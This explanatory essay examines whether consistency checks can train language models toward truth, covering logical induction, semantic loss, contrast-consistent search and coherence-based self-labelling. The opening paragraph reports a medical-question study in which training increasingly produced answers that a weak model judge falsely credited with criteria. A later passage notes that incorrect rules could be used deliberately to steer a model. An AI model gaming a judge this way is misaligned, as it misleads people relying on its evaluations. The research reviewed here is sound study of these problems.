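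Developers who have no checker often write a list of criteria for a good answer and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. In one study of medical questions, a weak judge increasingly credited answers with criteria they did not meet. These mistakes rose from 39% of newly credited criteria early in training to 65% later. A stronger judge did not show this trend, but when other models compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of the questions.

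## Could consistency alone serve as the training signal?

Most factual claims have no proof checker, but a program can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Training for consistency can determine how a model treats valid formulas, but not how it treats factual statements. The methods that have used consistency to make language models more accurate also relied on facts that people supplied or on what the models had learned from ordinary text.

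### What coherence requires

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman formalised what it means for probabilities over the sentences of a logical language to be coherent, that is, consistent with each other. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, build on his work and define a coherent probability P by two rules, in addition to the requirement that it is never negative:

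- If φ is valid, then P(φ) = 1.
- If no interpretation makes both φ and ψ true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that a conclusion is at least as probable as any statement that entails it.

These rules amount to spreading a total weight of 1 over the interpretations of the language. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the interpretations that make it true. A valid sentence is true under every interpretation, so it has probability 1 however the weight is spread, and a contradictory sentence has probability 0. The probability of any other sentence depends on the weights. Suppose a learner divides the weight between a world that contains only sparrows and a world that also contains a penguin.

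| Weight on the sparrow world | "Everything can fly or cannot" | "Some animal both can and cannot fly" | "Every bird can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

All three rows are coherent. A learner with the probabilities in the last row is badly wrong about birds, but nobody could discover this by checking its probabilities against each other.

If the learner put all the weight on the sparrow world, "every bird can fly" would have probability 1, just like a valid formula. Probability 1 is a sign of validity only if the learner gives a probability above 0 to every sentence that is true under some interpretation. Hutter and colleagues call this condition "strongly Cournot", after the mathematician Antoine Cournot, and others call it non-dogmatism.

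No program can be coherent over full first-order logic and also give every invalid formula a probability below 1. If a program could calculate such probabilities to any desired accuracy, it would eventually identify every invalid formula by showing that its probability was below 1. Another program can list the valid formulas, so the two together would decide validity, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A program can be coherent if it is dogmatic, meaning that it gives some invalid formulas probability 1. For example, it could fix the domain as one sparrow, one bat and one penguin and give probability 1 to whatever is true there. But this approach fails if the learner has to accept the usual axioms of arithmetic.

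A learner with limited time also cannot be coherent. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic entails this, so a coherent learner must be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if the learner has never calculated the digit.

### A market in mathematical statements

The last example, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), proposes a weaker standard that a computer can meet. It treats the learner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and each day the learner sets a price at which it must both buy and sell. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps publishing new theorems. This could be a group of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database.

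A trader is a program that uses the prices up to the current day to decide what to buy and sell. Its possible gains and losses are calculated by valuing its shares under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The learner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader exploits it, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

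Suppose the learner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than the $4.50 it has spent by day 9. By day 10 it has paid $5 for shares worth $10, and by day 100 it has made a profit of $50. The learner can prevent this only by raising its price towards $1.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose the published theorems include "φ or ψ" but φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30. One share of each costs 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least $1 because at least one of the statements is true. The learner's prices therefore have to fit the logical relations between statements as well as the theorems themselves.

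Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. A logical inductor's price for each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, the prices are coherent, with every provable statement at 1 and every refutable one at 0.

A much simpler program could also reach 1 on every provable statement, by starting each one at 0 and raising it to 1 when it finds a proof. A logical inductor's advantage is that it can recognise a pattern before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For any particular input n, the statement "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. But the proof for input 1 might take a day, and each later proof ten times as long as the one before, so the fifth would take 10,000 days.

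For all large enough n, a logical inductor prices the nth statement close to $1 by day n, however long its proof takes. If the prices kept falling short, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share and holding it until the statement was proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

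"Logical Induction" also calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical". At each step the algorithm must find prices that a growing collection of traders can't exploit, and it uses computing resources inefficiently. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The algorithm shows that a learner can come to favour theorems before anyone proves them, but developers can't train a language model with it.

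A logical inductor also needs more than consistency, because the published theorems determine what it must be consistent with. Conditioning its probabilities on a new axiom produces another logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. If the new axiom is "every bird can fly", and it contradicts nothing else in the set, the inductor reasons from it as competently as from a true one.

### Penalties for broken rules

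For neural networks, researchers use a simpler penalty called the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced. Imagine choosing the truth value of each statement at random, using the network's own probabilities. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that the result obeys a given rule. For the rule "if A, then B", where the network gives A the probability a and B the probability b, the loss is

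L = −log(1 − a(1 − b)),

because the only way to break the rule is for A to be true and B false.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) apply this to language models. They ask a model questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?", measure the probability it gives to "yes", and train it to be consistent with the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. The table shows the loss for this rule alone and for the rule combined with the fact that a daffodil is a flower.

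| Probability of "flower" | Probability of "mortal" | Loss, rule alone | Loss, rule and fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 3.51 |

With the rule alone, the model can lower its loss either by raising the probability that daffodils are mortal or by lowering the probability that they are flowers, and here the second gives the lower loss. Calanzone and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), that consistency alone can make a model less factual for this reason. They therefore add known facts to the rules, which changes the loss to −log(ab), so lowering the probability that daffodils are flowers now raises the loss.

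In one experiment they trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85 entities. They scored its factual answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds the true statements without accepting false ones. After ordinary cross-entropy training on a limited set of facts, the model scored 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were negative and it learned to answer "false" to almost everything. Semantic-loss training on the same set raised the score to 0.96. When the training set included three quarters of the available facts, cross-entropy scored 0.97 and the semantic loss 0.95, so the rules helped mostly by making up for missing facts.

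They also trained Meta's Llama-2-7B with different sets of rules. In the table, the middle score column shows how often the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The last column shows the share of implications that the model's answers were consistent with.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Facts (F1) | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
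| Cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Semantic loss: negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Semantic loss: implication with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Semantic loss: both sets of rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The model trained on the negation rule comes closest to a test of consistency alone, because that rule contains no facts. It became more consistent about negation, but its score for facts fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper's text describes a factual improvement for this model, which doesn't match the table. The best score for facts came from a model whose rules included known facts.

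That model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time, because its rules didn't cover negation. Training for one kind of consistency evidently doesn't produce the others. Even the much larger Llama-2-70B, without this training, answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether it is not one.

Some of the training carried over to new subjects. After learning rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, Llama-2-7B scored 0.72 on facts about their subcategories, up from 0.21 before training. But its consistency on the reversed form of the rules ("if it is not mortal, it is not a flower") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

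The method assumes that the rules are correct. Calanzone and colleagues warn that incorrect rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent, and that someone could deliberately use them to steer it. One of their examples in the earlier paper is the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly. Combined with the fact that a penguin is a bird, this rule would train a model to say that penguins can fly.

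Correct rules may also add little when a network already learns from labelled answers. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested rules written by language models on tasks such as sudoku. Even when these rules were equivalent to the reference rules, adding a semantic loss changed the average F1 by at most 0.02. Sudoku, where the rules exclude most combinations of answers, gained more, from 0.11 to 0.15. The paper suggests that training on labels had already taught the networks to avoid most impossible combinations.

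### Searching a network for consistent answers

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 that consistency could reveal what a model knows without any rules about the world. Their method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe on its activations. Each question appears twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe's outputs for the two versions are p⁺ and p⁻, its loss is

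L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises a probe that gives both versions 0.5 and so favours neither.

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used known answers to decide.

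The ambiguity goes well beyond a choice between two ends. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe has learned nothing about which answer is true.

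The theorem proves only that such probes exist. To test which probes training produces in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews. Each question had two versions, one calling the review positive and the other calling it negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had classified the reviews well with the original prompts. With the added words, their accuracy fell to chance level, 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

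A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. In another test, the prompt showed Alice correctly identifying the topic of each text, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, even though the prompt didn't state her opinion of those texts. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

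The experiments don't prove that the probes represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe in the film test may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. But either explanation is evidence against the claim that a low loss identifies truth.

The consistency term may not have caused the method's earlier successes. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, ignores the requirement that the two probabilities add up to 1. Yet Scott Emmons noted that a version of it had been about 97% to 98% as effective as the method in the original experiments. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracy. Most of the benefit probably came from comparing the two versions of each question.

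Adding more consistency rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem. Representing the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people and famous individuals helps a model predict text from the internet. If a group's beliefs are consistent, they pass the same consistency tests as the truth.

### Labels that predict each other

A newer method looks for consistency across many questions at once. Wen and colleagues introduced it as internal coherence maximisation in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It searches for labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from the other labels. For large datasets, the procedure works as follows:

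1. The pretrained model labels every example, and a program repairs contradictions. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be "correct".
2. The program divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the others and uses that copy to relabel the group.
3. It repairs any new contradictions, combines the groups, trains the model on the updated labels and repeats the process.

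No step uses human labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched ordinary training on correct labels. This result is much stronger than those of contrast-consistent search, and it suggests that pretrained models contain usable information about which answers are correct.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* also offers an explanation based on coherence, which it measures by how probable the pretrained model finds a whole set of answers. When the model is used as a code, a more probable set takes fewer bits to encode, so maximising coherence means choosing the set with the shortest description. The paper argues that the pretrained model is the best code available in practice, since pretraining uses the largest sample of text. It therefore describes the method as unsupervised but the full training process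 as semi-supervised.

On this account, the method's success depends on pretraining. If the correct answers are the most regular ones for the model, the search should find them. But a shared misconception can also produce a regular set of labels, in which each wrong label helps predict the next. Krestnikov's models mostly showed no preference between the correct solutions and one consistent set of errors. Repeated relabelling could turn even a slight preference for either set into definite labels throughout, so it might correct a model's errors or entrench them.

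### When a consistent falsehood runs into something else

Krestnikov's false rule for brackets turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. A model can use it on every problem in the corpus without giving two different answers to the same problem, so comparing its answers doesn't expose the error. A conflict appears only when the model derives something further. For example, if x is 0, the false rule gives 5, but the expression in the bracket is also 5, and 3 times 5 is 15.

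To notice this conflict, the model has to substitute a number, work out the bracket another way and compare the results. Next-token training doesn't require that comparison, since a model can predict both the false solutions in algebra exercises and the correct products in multiplication tables with low loss. A developer who wanted to use the conflict would have to make the model derive such consequences and penalize it when they disagree.

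The penalty still wouldn't determine what the model gives up. The model could abandon the false rule, but it could also deny that 3 times 5 is 15. That would create further conflicts, for example with 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, and if the model also checks those, abandoning the false rule probably requires fewer changes. The model could also treat the brackets in these exercises as a different notation in which the rule is right, which would remove the conflict without correcting anything.

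Factual errors work the same way. Given that penguins exist, at most two of the statements "every bird can fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins cannot fly" can be true together, so coherent probabilities for the three add up to at most 2. If a model gives both statements about penguins a probability of 0.95, it can give "every bird can fly" at most 0.1. But if it starts with 0.95 for "every bird can fly" and for "penguins are birds", coherence instead limits the true statement "penguins cannot fly" to 0.1.

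A search for contradictions can also stop too early. First-order statements have infinitely many consequences, and no general method can tell whether the ones not yet derived include a contradiction. And if a model's training text never mentions a flightless bird, "every bird can fly" may not conflict with anything the model has learned, however many consequences it derives.
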